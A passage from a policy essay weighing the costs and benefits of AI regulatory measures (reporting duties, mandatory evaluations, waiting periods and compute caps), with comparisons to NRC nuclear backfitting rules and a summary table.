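An agency analysing a cap needs to know what models can do, how often they cause accidents and how much compute developers use. Reporting and evaluation would supply these facts. If the agency first had to prove the benefits of collecting them, it might lack the data to do so. Casper and colleagues make a similar case for process rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the value of frontier regulation lies in "anticipatory and evidence-gathering ends".

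As a rough test of the argument, suppose the government might mistakenly impose a useless cap that costs $50 billion. Reporting, which costs about $12 million a year at the highest industry estimate, would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-4,000 chance of preventing that mistake. Thirty evaluations at $10 million each would need a chance of about 1 in 170. But if every release had to wait 30 days for its evaluation, at a cost of $12 billion a year, the chance would have to be about 1 in 4. The lighter test therefore makes sense for the evaluations themselves but not for a long compulsory wait.

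Information can also save lives directly by revealing a danger that developers can fix, which would lower these requirements further. But it is worthless if nobody reads it or if no finding would change the decision. Developers might also search less thoroughly for dangerous abilities if finding them led to new restrictions.

Nuclear regulation has a lighter test of this kind for requests for information, which the NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* distinguish from backfits. Under a separate rule, the NRC generally has to explain before making a request why the burden of answering is reasonable given the possible importance of the safety issue. It does not have to show that the answers will substantially improve safety.

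Critics can reply that light duties usually grow heavier. After Fukushima, the NRC used its power to request information to make American plants reassess their earthquake and flood risks, and some took years to finish. Environmental impact statements grew even though Congress never required agencies to choose the least harmful project. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality-control requirements account for 23% of nuclear plants' concrete costs and 41% of their steel costs. Much of that work is documenting that ordinary materials meet the standard.

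AI thresholds could come to cover more companies without any change in the law. If the price of compute halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, and many more companies could afford one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies may arrange their training to stay just below a threshold, and that regulators may respond with audits that burden everyone without making AI safer.

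This is a good reason to limit the exemption, but not to require a full analysis at the start. Congress could exempt reporting and testing requirements only while their total cost stayed below, say, $100 million a year, and have the requirements expire after three years unless the agency published what it had learned. It could also copy the NRC's broad definition of a backfit, so that a new staff interpretation would need an analysis if it greatly increased the burden. A power to block models would need an analysis from the start, because blocking a model can cost far more than testing it.

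### Matching the analysis to the measure

The table is a synthesis, and no government has adopted it. Its amounts come from the estimates and illustrations given earlier, and some are little more than guesses.

| Measure | Cost | Reversibility | Information produced | Suitable form of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | About $0.5 million to $12 million a year for the industry | High; companies lose only the time already spent | High, if the agency has staff to read the reports | Short published estimate of the burden, with a review or expiry date; an automatability trigger if small companies are covered |
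| Mandatory evaluation | About $235,000 to $10 million per model; about $12 billion a year more if every release waits 30 days | High for the tests; lower if blocked models lose their market | High, if the tests are reliable | Short published estimate for the tests; break-even and cost-effectiveness analysis for a long wait or a power to block |
| Waiting period | Slower progress in AI; no reliable total | Medium; the agency can end the wait, but a lost lead may not return | Low, unless researchers use the time for safety work | Cost-effectiveness analysis of the delay and of what researchers could learn during it, with an expiry date |
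| Compute cap | About $30 billion to $150 billion a year if it delays AI by one year; more if it is permanent | Low to medium; the government can lift it, but may not recover lost cures, investment or a lead over rivals | Low; it prevents tests of larger models | Full published analysis of alternatives with break-even figures, but no strict net-benefit test; in an emergency, a temporary cap with the analysis due before it expires; otherwise, a cap analysed in advance that waits for a warning sign |
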